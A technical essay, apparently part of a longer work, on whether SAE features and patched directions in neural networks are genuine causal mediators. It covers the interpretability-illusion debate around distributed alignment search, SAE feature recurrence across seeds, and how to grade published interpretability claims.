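A patch can change the output exactly as predicted and still work through a pathway the unedited model never uses. The patched feature then looks like a causal mediator without being one. Requiring ablation as well as patching doesn't always catch the mistake.

### A three-coordinate example

Lamsiyah and colleagues give a minimal example. An activation has three coordinates, and the later layers compute the output h₂ + h₃. On input A the activation is h_A = (2, 0, 1), and on input B it is h_B = (0, 0, 0), so the output is 1 on A and 0 on B. Coordinate 1 differs between the inputs, but the later layers ignore it. Coordinate 2 could change the output, but it is 0 on both inputs. Coordinate 3 produces the difference in output.

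Suppose an experimenter patches from A into B along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. This copies only the part of the activation that lies along v:

h′_B = h_B + [v · (h_A − h_B)] v = (0, 0, 0) + √2 v = (1, 1, 0)

The output rises from 0 to 1, as it would if v carried the signal, but coordinate 3 is still 0. Coordinate 1, which the later layers ignore, determined the size of the patch, and coordinate 2, which is normally inactive, produced its effect.

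The reverse patch also works. Copying B's value along v into A gives (2, 0, 1) − (1, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Coordinate 3 keeps its usual value of 1, but the patch cancels it by lowering coordinate 2 to −1. Since B has nothing along v, this patch is also an ablation of v. The direction therefore passes both the ablation and patching tests, with no interaction between v and the rest of the activation. Copying the whole activation from A into B also raises the output by 1, so the effect of patching along v is no larger than it should be.

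Testing the two parts of v separately exposes the problem.

| Copied from A into B | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The component along v | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Coordinate 1 alone (the disconnected part of v) | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinate 2 alone (the dormant part of v) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinate 3 alone | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Neither part of v does anything alone. The patch works only because v joins a part that varies to a part that matters.

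This check assumes that the three coordinates are the right units. If v is used as an axis instead, h_A has a component of √2 along it and the output has a slope of 1/√2. v then accounts for √2 × 1/√2 = 1, the entire output, and the other two axes contribute nothing in total, so v is the natural carrier of the signal in these coordinates. Calling v illusory therefore requires a reason to prefer the original coordinates, for instance that they belong to different components of the model.

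### The experiments on GPT-2

The example is a version of an argument in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). The paper studies the Mary-and-John task, in which GPT-2 small has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. According to earlier work, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this position signal into the residual stream and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The MLP in layer 8, a small feed-forward network between them, contributes little.

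The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer in the intended way. They trained one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. A matrix compresses the MLP's 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space cannot affect the output. They removed the part of the MLP direction that lay in those dimensions and patched along the rest. Every dimension of the residual stream can affect at least one later component, so there they removed the part that three name mover heads don't read.

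The table shows the average fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| Patch | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

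The residual-stream direction loses little of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, while the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so the MLP direction was not simply overfit to its training examples.

Makelov and colleagues consider another reading, in which the MLP contains two subspaces that carry the position signal and cancel each other. They admit that a "true" explanation is hard to define, but they think cancellation is unlikely. Their best evidence is that DAS found an even more effective direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, and that direction can't reflect anything the MLP learned.

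They expect similar directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP's hidden activations will usually vary with the signal, because its input does, and some hidden direction will write the signal to the output, because the output matrix can write in any residual-stream direction. They also found such directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, where patching along one could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This would explain why editing one MLP's weights can change a fact even when that layer doesn't seem to store it.

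One direction in the MLP can have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it, because the rest of the activation can push the answer back. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to first order, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. If that approximation holds here, the rest of the MLP activation contributes about −8 − 46.7 = −55 percentage points. Even the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, by 17 points.

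Training for a large effect favours such directions. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a small Qwen model judges a film review, and intervening on a single DAS direction just before the output moves the verdict three times as far as replacing the entire input does. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to target the input's actual effect. An effect larger than that of the whole activation is therefore a warning sign, though the three-coordinate example shows that an effect of the same size doesn't rule out the problem.

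### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They point out that natural activations usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation will often have a disconnected part. Removing that part could make a correct direction look illusory.

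They illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper, whose hidden activation is (x, 0, x) and whose output is 2h₂ + h₃. Coordinate 3 carries the signal to the output. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a part the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along the remainder keeps only 20% of the effect.

The calculation depends on not rescaling the remainder, which has a squared length of 0.2. Makelov and colleagues' test, however, patches along a direction of length one. Rescaling the remainder to that length multiplies its effect by 1/0.2 = 5 and restores it to 100%, although a footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the loss worse. The test therefore rejects neither the correct direction nor the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The output is a single number that depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so any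 direction with some effect leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1) as its remainder. The test can distinguish good directions from bad ones only when later layers depend on many dimensions, as they do in GPT-2.

The objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues call this a failure to find anything, since they have seen rates of around 85% in their own work. They also note that the logit difference can halve without visibly changing behaviour, as when a probability moves from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues answer that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with an effect of this size would change the prediction. In the experiments on facts, they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may have learned only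 to return the other prompt's answer, so these experiments are weak evidence that a properly trained search would be misled.

The two groups agree about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the residual-stream direction changed the answer in about 70% of cases and the MLP direction in 4%, and they too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any position information. A successful patch doesn't show that the unedited model uses the patched direction. This part of the original argument still stands, and the random-weights result supports it well. Wu and colleagues are also right that directions normally have a part that later layers don't read, so finding one proves nothing by itself. A better test is whether the part that later layers do read already varies between natural inputs.

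### Single SAE features

An SAE is less prone to this problem than DAS because it doesn't train its directions to change the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) makes a similar argument for its own subspaces, and adds that it patches them in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.

The reconstruction loss also discourages dormant parts, because a decoder direction that points partly along something that never varies usually makes reconstruction less accurate. For example, an SAE can reconstruct h_A = (2, 0, 1) exactly with the direction (2, 0, 1)/√5. With v, the closest reconstruction is (1, 1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 3 out of a squared norm of 5.

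This protection is incomplete. A researcher who searches tens of thousands of features for the one with the largest effect reintroduces some of the optimisation that using an SAE avoids. Large edits can also activate a dormant pathway without any optimisation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small network, in which one unit is active only if h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is positive. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The sum is not positive for any of these, so the unit is always inactive on natural inputs.

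Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the sum is 0.5. The network switches its answer to A solely because of the normally silent unit. Researchers use this edit, called difference-in-means steering, as a baseline for SAEs.

Such an edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network with a third class, C, the same edit gives the answer A when a context variable is low but C when it is 0.9, a value at which the unedited network would never answer C. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far edited activations depart from natural ones and testing edits in varied contexts. They also suggest checking for units that become active only after the edit. Patching an SAE feature with values it takes on natural inputs reduces the risk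 but doesn't remove it, because those values may never occur together with the rest of the activation.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, classify such problems using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three kinds of causal question, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before. The table adapts the paper's example, refusal of harmful requests, to a single feature.

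| Kind of question | Example | What the answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Is the feature more active when the model refuses? | One can predict refusal from the feature | Whether the model uses the feature |
| Intervention | Does changing the feature change how often the model refuses? | The edit affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the model's refusal mechanism, and whether the edit works on new kinds of prompt |
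| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change to the feature would have made it refuse? | That change would have caused refusal in this run | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

Label tests and probes test whether a feature tracks a concept, and ablation and steering test whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour. Calling a feature *the* mediator of a behaviour is a stronger claim, because it concerns what the unedited model would have done without the feature and rules out other routes to the behaviour.

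A steering direction is at first only a way for an experimenter to change the model's behaviour. It may still mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and the effect may pass through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. In the three-coordinate example, adding more of v always raises the output, although A doesn't produce its output through v. Joshi and colleagues would want further evidence before treating a direction as one of the model's own variables. The direction should work on other kinds of input and affect little besides the concept, and combining it with other interventions should give the results that the proposed mechanism predicts.

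They are more pessimistic about counterfactuals, which they call largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for the simplest case, since an experimenter can run the same prompt through a deterministic model with and without the feature ablated and see whether the answer changes. It is harder to decide what the ablation represents. Setting a feature to zero may correspond to "the same prompt without this concept", or it may produce an activation that no prompt would.

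In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues found that about half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They judged the strength of a claim partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so part of the gap may come from habits of wording rather than mistaken beliefs.

### Stating the assumptions

In May 2026, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, proposed a rule for publications. An identification assumption is a condition that has to hold for a result to support one causal explanation over its rivals. For patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel route. For SAEs, they list four:

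- Basis recoverability: the SAE finds the model's own features, not an arbitrary alternative set.
- Atomicity: its features do not divide into simpler ones.
- Monosemanticity: each feature stands for one coherent concept.
- Completeness: the SAE captures every feature that matters causally.

Few claims need all four. The claim that ablating a feature lowers the probability of "France" needs none of them, while the claim that the feature is the model's own variable for cities needs at least basis recoverability and monosemanticity. Completeness matters when someone presents a set of features as the whole mechanism, and the large role of error terms in sparse feature circuits is evidence against completeness. Atomicity is less important for mediation, because a city feature could carry an input's effect even if a larger SAE would split it by continent.

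Under the proposed rule, researchers would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. In a numbered section, they would list their assumptions, give evidence for each, and either test it or say what finding would count against it. They would also explain how their conclusions change if an assumption fails.

To show the need for the rule, two people independently coded 30 interpretability papers using only their titles, abstracts, research areas, venues and years. They found no paper with a dedicated section on identification assumptions. They also found that 19 or 26 of the papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, offered a validation measure, such as faithfulness or the size of an ablation effect, as causal support without stating the assumptions behind it. All six SAE papers did so either way.

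The count of zero is weak evidence, because an abstract would rarely mention a dedicated section on assumptions even if the paper had one. A separate audit of ten papers is better evidence because it included searches of the main text. It also found no dedicated section, but six of the papers discussed their assumptions in part. One person coded the papers, and Lin and Liu had picked them deliberately, so the result is a poor guide to how common the practice is.

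Agreement between the two coders of the 30 papers was also low. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a validation measure. Lin and Liu attribute the low agreement on disclosure to papers stating their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule would have the same effect. Their proposal doesn't depend on these counts, because if a paper states that its patch uses no dormant route, a reviewer knows which experiment to ask for.

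### When prediction and control are enough

Many uses of SAEs need no account of the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues discuss the pragmatic position of Nanda and others (2025) that researchers should choose measurable tasks that advance their ultimate goal and judge methods by success on those tasks. Lin and Liu consider a similar objection, that interpretability is engineering and not causal science, and answer that engineers can avoid causal language. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a feature can remain useful for control after its mechanistic interpretation has failed.

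Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test set may not carry over to new inputs. They cite edited facts that revert when someone rephrases the question, steering vectors that have the wrong strength on unfamiliar inputs, and probes that fail when the data change. Nobody can predict where a method will fail without some idea of why it works.

How much a misidentified mechanism matters depends on what the intervention is used for. In the three-coordinate example, adding (1, 1, 0) to the activation raises the output by 1 on every input, regardless of how the model normally computes it.

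Monitoring and suppression based on v can fail. Suppose a new input has the activation (0, 0, 1), with the natural signal present but coordinate 1 at zero. The output is 1, but the activation has no component along v. A monitor that tracks v misses the signal, and ablating v removes nothing, so the output stays at 1. An engineer who had tested only on inputs like A and B would have seen perfect detection and perfect suppression. A more varied test set could have revealed the failure, but only if it included inputs on which coordinates 1 and 3 differ. By checking the two parts of v separately, the engineer would have learned to look for such inputs.

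## Replication across seeds and tasks

Under the working rule, evidence for a causal mediator should recur across seeds and tasks. Four things can change between runs of an experiment, and a repeated result supports a different conclusion depending on which one changed.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a repeated result supports |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE's training seed | The model and the training text | The finding does not depend on one SAE's random start |
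| The model's training seed | The model's design and training data | The finding is not peculiar to one trained network |
| The prompts or rollouts | The SAE, the feature and the task | The effect is not peculiar to the examples tested |
| The task | The SAE and the feature | More than one computation uses the feature |

The word "seed" alone is ambiguous. The episode seeds in the Octo experiment, for instance, were not training seeds. Even reusing a training seed doesn't guarantee an identical SAE. Bal found that repeated runs match to the last digit only within a single computing environment.

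### Matching the features of two SAEs

The features of an SAE come in no particular order, so feature 12 of one SAE doesn't correspond to feature 12 of another. The simplest way to match a feature is to take the feature in the second SAE whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to it, but several features may then have the same match. One-to-one assignment gives each feature a different match and maximizes the total similarity across all pairs.

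Suppose feature A₁ has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with B₁ and 0.91 with B₂, while A₂ has 0.91 with B₁ and 0.34 with B₂. A₁ and A₂ are both closest to B₁. The one-to-one assignment that maximizes total cosine similarity pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, for a total of 1.82, compared with 1.28 for the other pairing.

In practice, the choice of method matters little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two methods matched nearly the same features. The threshold matters more. Most studies count a match at a cosine of 0.7 or above, which is far above chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with it. But 0.7 is still a loose standard, since it allows an angle of 45 degrees between matched features.

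*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting every score for the similarity between two SAEs beside the score for random directions. It finds that when computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity is still within 1.5% of the random value.

### How many features recur

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two 32,768-feature SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the SAE's seed. They matched the features twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction, which sets how strongly a feature responds to an input. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. In Llama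 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%.

With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new SAE, only about 1% would have no counterpart (0.58⁸ = 0.013). So some features must recur nearly every time and others almost never. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this with 96 SAEs for GPT-2, where 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs and 10% recurred in at most 5%.

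Some features that don't recur are still readable. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a feature whose label, "definite articles and other words in legal language", scored 0.91 in a detection test. The feature it was matched with in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 with it and a label about punctuation.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They score two SAEs by the average cosine over the m one-to-one pairs:

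consistency = (1/m) Σ |cos(dⱼ, d′ⱼ)|, where d′ⱼ is the direction of feature j's partner

Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active, reached an average similarity of 0.80 on Pythia 160M. This doesn't mean that 80% of features recurred. They also used half as many features as Paulo and Belrose, ignored the encoder, and picked the training settings that gave the most consistent SAEs.

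The two groups also disagree about which SAE design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, and Song and colleagues found the reverse. Gerasimov and colleagues' results support the first finding. In their ReLU SAEs, under 1% of features were unstable (recurring in at most 5% of the other SAEs), compared with 5–12% for TopK, but the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance at similar sparsity.

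Features of larger SAEs recur less often across seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) compared pairs of SAEs trained from different seeds on Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns a whole text into one vector.

| Features in each SAE | Features matched at 0.7 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

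The share of matched features falls as SAEs grow, but their number rises. Going from 4,096 to 32,768 features adds 28,672 features and 14,292 matches, so about half of the extra features recur. In Peng and colleagues' theory, an SAE recovers the most common concepts first, and a larger one also recovers rarer concepts. Song and colleagues' data fit this theory, since the average cosine between partners rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. But Peng and colleagues tried only one alternative seed per size. Their largest SAE in this test also had twice as many active features per text as the other two, and in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, having more active features lowers the overlap by itself.

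The amount of training also affects how many features replicate. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma 2 2B's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of its features had a strict match there. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Even in Gerasimov and colleagues' longest runs, though, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

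### Subspaces that recur when features do not

When a feature has no match in a second SAE, the second SAE may not represent the information, or it may represent the same subspace with different directions. Suppose one SAE has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets are orthogonal and span the same space, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none of them match.

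Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in much the same subspace. They computed the main axes of the unstable features' directions in one SAE and tested how well those axes described the unstable features of another. The axes did almost as well as the other SAE's own. An artificial example with 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a single plane shows how this can happen. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 nearly every time, while the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

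The example shows that a crowded subspace is enough to make features unstable, but instability in GPT-2 may have other causes. The recurring subspace in GPT-2 is also very large. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features occupy about 60% of the dimensions of the activation space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Researchers would therefore learn little about any particular concept from a finding about "the unstable subspace", unless somebody finds smaller recurring subspaces inside it.

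Unstable features also affect the model's predictions less. Removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's next-token predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were active less than half as often, but four times as many were removed, so their lower activity doesn't explain the smaller damage.

### Ablating a feature and its match

Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects. Karl Li's *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, from November 2026, measures the effects themselves. It uses DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision models that turn an image into a set of vectors, mostly one for each small patch. The test has three steps:

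1. Ablate a feature on every vector at one layer, keeping the SAE error term, and record the change in the model's final output, δ.
2. Ablate the feature's match in an SAE trained from another seed, and record the change δ′.
3. Compare the two changes over 500 images that neither SAE saw in training:

output error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two changes can be at most half the size of the first. The error would be 1 if ablating the match did nothing, and exactly 0.25 if ablating it had the same effect at half the strength.

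Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and matched each feature to one in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

| Setting | Features per SAE | Active features per vector | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 (33%) |
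| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 (58%) |

The controls show that the matches don't pass merely because any two ablations look alike. In each setting, Li matched the features to those in SAEs whose directions stayed random throughout training, and none of the 3,200 pairs passed. None of the 4,608 pairs made by shuffling the matches among trained features passed either. The counts for the real matches barely changed on 500 new images. The limit of 0.25 is Li's choice, but a stricter limit of 0.1 or a looser one of 0.5 doesn't change the order of the settings. The share that passes ranges from 7.5% to 61% across settings at 0.1, and from 16% to 75% at 0.5.

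The three settings differ in several ways, so the table can't show why the shares vary so much. A preliminary run at layer 11 of DINOv2 allows a cleaner comparison. It used SAEs with 6,144 features, and 41% of pairs passed, compared with 70% when the SAEs had half as many features. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that features recur more in smaller SAEs.

In the three settings, every pair that passed had both decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7. However, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this condition at layer 6 of DINOv2 still failed.

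Li also tried to rebuild each feature's contribution from a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE, which should work if the second SAE has only split the feature into parts. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 weakly matched pairs, and at most 11 of them passed this way. So even if a second SAE covers the same subspace, its features may be active in the wrong places, and no fixed set of weights can correct that.

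Passing this test shows that an edit is repeatable, but not that the feature mediates any particular action. The test only compares two ablations over the model's whole output and involves no steering or patching.

### The same direction with a different effect

A simpler calculation at the edited layer shows how two features can point the same way and still act differently. Let c be the cosine between their directions. List each feature's activations over all the image vectors, and let ρ be the cosine between the two lists and r the length of the second list divided by the length of the first. Each contribution is an activation times a direction of length one, so expanding the square gives

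layer error = Σ‖z′d′ − zd‖² / Σz² = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Suppose the first feature has activations (2, 2, 0, 0) on four patches and the second has (2, 0, 2, 0). They are equally strong, so r = 1, and ρ = 4/8 = 0.5. Even if their directions are identical, the layer error is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so ablating the second feature approximates ablating the first only as well as doing nothing would.

| Case | c | ρ | r | Layer error |
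|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, partly different patches | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Same direction and patches, half the strength | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Small differences in direction and activity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Direction at the usual threshold, same activity | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

The last row shows that the usual threshold, c = 0.7, is loose. At that value, the error is at least 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, whatever the strength of the second feature. Li also made copies of each SAE that kept every direction but swapped the rules for when the features are active. All 640 pairs had a decoder cosine of 1, and none passed the output test.

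The layer error takes little compute because the later layers don't have to run. At layer 6 of DINOv2, it added about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the output test. Predicting a pass whenever the layer error was at most 0.25 was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li added this rule after seeing the main results, but it did about as well on a fresh sample of features. The rule is still only a screen, because one pair with a layer error of 0.178 had an output error of 0.451 and kept failing the output test on new images.

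### Why three passes are not a one-in-8,000 coincidence

If a feature beats its random controls at the 5% level in three SAEs trained from different seeds, the three tests may not be independent, because they share a model and a set of prompts. If removing some direction happens to do unusual damage on these prompts, the corresponding feature will pass in every SAE that has learned the direction. The probability that a feature with no special role passes all three tests can therefore be higher than 1 in 8,000, which is the product of the three 5% probabilities.

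If the three test scores follow a normal distribution and each pair has the same correlation, the chance of passing all three by luck is as follows.

| Correlation between the scores | Chance that all three pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 200 |
| 0.9 | about 1 in 40 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 |

The correlation is usually unknown, so the only safe figure is 1 in 20. Li's results show how strongly the outcomes for one feature can be correlated. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed. If the outcomes in the four other SAEs were independent, about one feature in 5,000 would pass in all four, but one in 13 did. Comparisons between pairs of SAEs are not independent either, because the ten pairs formed by five SAEs come from only five training runs.

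Using new prompts for each SAE prevents one lucky set of prompts from deciding the result, but a feature can still pass because its direction happens to have a large effect. One ordinary feature in 20 has a larger effect than 95% of its peers, and it will keep that advantage on new prompts and in every SAE that learns it. Researchers can make such a feature less likely to pass by adding matched controls, but not by adding seeds. Repeating the test with new SAE seeds is still useful because it shows whether the finding depends on one SAE.

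### Retraining the model

Using the same model for every test is fine if the claim is only about that model. A claim about language models in general requires tests on other models, and matching features between models is difficult because two models can store the same information along different axes.

In *Features of SAEs are universal*, Jordan McCann (2026) examined nine versions of Pythia 70M with different model seeds. The closest feature directions in two models had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. Yet when McCann applied one model's SAE to another's activations, it usually reconstructed them worse than a constant guess would. Rotating the activations to align with the first model's raised the explained variance to 0.85–0.99.

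These results are hard to reconcile. If the models' axes differ by a random rotation, as McCann concludes, the feature directions should differ by the same rotation, and the cosines between them should be close to chance. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random directions and changed little in training. A shared starting point is a known risk. According to Paulo and Belrose, all the SAEs in Google's Gemma Scope collection used one seed, which probably inflates the matches others have found between its layers.

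The success after rotation is also weak evidence that the models share features, because the SAEs did about as well (0.94 to 0.98) on random noise with matching mean and covariance.

Features from different models can be matched by comparing when they are active on the same texts, which avoids having to align the models' axes. Peng and colleagues did this for two embedding models from different companies, with 131,072 features each. About 11,000 features, or 8%, had a counterpart whose activations correlated at 0.7 or more. This is a harder test than retraining one model with a new seed, since the two models differ in almost everything. Testing whether the matched features also have similar effects would require ablating them in each model.

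### How different the tasks must be

In the invented city example, replacing "Lyon" with "Osaka" changes the prompt but not the task. Changing "She was born in" to "Her birthplace is" tests whether the effect depends on wording, but the model still has to name a country. A new task should use the same information for something else, such as naming the local language or deciding which of two words is a city. If ablation and patching also work there, several computations probably use the feature. If they work only when the answer is a country, the feature may just promote country names.

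How different the tasks need to be depends on the claim. Varied prompts that involve the step from a city to its country are enough to test whether a feature mediates only that step. To claim that it is the model's city feature, researchers need tasks that all involve cities but otherwise differ as much as possible, including in their template and answer format. If the feature fails on a task very different from the others, the claim is limited to the tasks where it works.

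The broader claim also implies that some tasks, such as arithmetic, should be unaffected. If an effect recurs where the label gives no reason to expect it, that is evidence against the label, as with Jin and colleagues' robot features.

It helps to choose the tasks and predict the results in advance. The predictions should be about the correct answer to each prompt rather than a fixed token. It also helps to count tasks separately from prompts, because a thousand prompts from two tasks give a precise measurement of each effect but only two tests of generality.

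An SAE's training text can also affect whether it learns the feature being tested. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five collections of text, some of which overlapped. Between 26% and 59% of feature directions matched from one collection to another, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Features that were common in both collections matched most often. So a feature may be missing from a second SAE only because its concept was rare in that SAE's training text.

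### What a failure to recur counts against

Song and colleagues give an example in which the SAE itself causes the disagreement. They trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data built from 80 known directions. The SAEs matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched one another at only 0.77. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the first figure covers only the 80 best matches and the second covers all 160 features. The SAEs had found most of the true directions but differed in their remaining features.

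Changing how an SAE is trained can change how often its features recur across seeds, even when the model stays the same. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the size of an SAE's weights. On Pythia 70M, the share of working features that recurred across three SAE seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Much of that rise occurred because the penalty disabled most of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 working in one SAE. The number of recurring features rose less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

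Steering success in the same study rose from 6.3% to 13.0% of trials, but Jedryszek and Crook had first dropped 115 of the 300 sampled features for lack of a valid label. Counting all of those as failures would lower the 13.0% to 8%. The study is good evidence that recurrence depends on how the SAE was trained, and weaker evidence that features from more stable SAEs steer better.

Instability across a whole SAE is a more serious warning. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had high label scores. Testing for recurrence can therefore detect a failure that label tests miss.

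Recurrence doesn't prove that a feature stands for one concept, since SAEs with the same design and training text can make the same mistakes. In SAEs with 4,096 features, 87% of features recur, but Peng and colleagues' SAE of that size includes a feature that responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise.

A feature's failure to recur in another SAE weakens some claims about it but not others. A label that predicts the feature's activity in new text is still accurate, and ablating the feature still has the same effect on the model, whichever SAE supplied the direction. But the claim that the feature is one of the model's own variables becomes doubtful, because the other SAE can reconstruct the activations about as well without it.

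Before giving up the claim that a direction is the model's feature for a concept, a researcher can train the second SAE for longer, compare the features' activations as well as their directions, and try to rebuild the feature's contribution from several other features. Rare features will still fail more often than common ones. For rare features, the safer claim is that the direction has a measured effect.

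## Published claims graded by the standard and by other scales

One can grade a published claim by going through the tests in order and finding the first that the evidence fails or that nobody has run. The three claims graded here are about a feature that is active when GPT-2 fails a task, features that stand for people's names, and features that seem to represent reasoning.

### The "keys" feature in GPT-2

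In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 Mary-and-John prompts and looked for SAE features that are more active when the model fails. It failed on 61. Among the 24,576 features of a public SAE at layer 8, feature 17,491 had the largest standardised difference between failures and successes, with an average activation of 10.3 on failures and 0.2 on successes. Its automatic label, which scored 96 out of 100, concerned cryptographic keys. In 45 of the prompts, one person gives the other "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these, compared with 19 of the other 255. An obvious explanation is that the word "keys" activates a concept of encryption, which then interferes with choosing the right name.

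The first problem is the cryptography label, because the feature probably responds to the word "key" in any sense. It is strongly active on text about keys changing hands in a shop, which is a hard negative for that label. The tokens it most promotes include "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding". Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi associate these with cryptography, but they also complete the words "keystroke", "keychain", "keycaps" and "keybinding".

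It also says nothing about failure beyond whether the prompt mentions keys. It was active on 42 failures and 3 successes, which matches the 45 "keys" prompts. A detector that only answers yes or no in this way has an AUC of

½ (1 + 42/61 − 3/239) = 0.838

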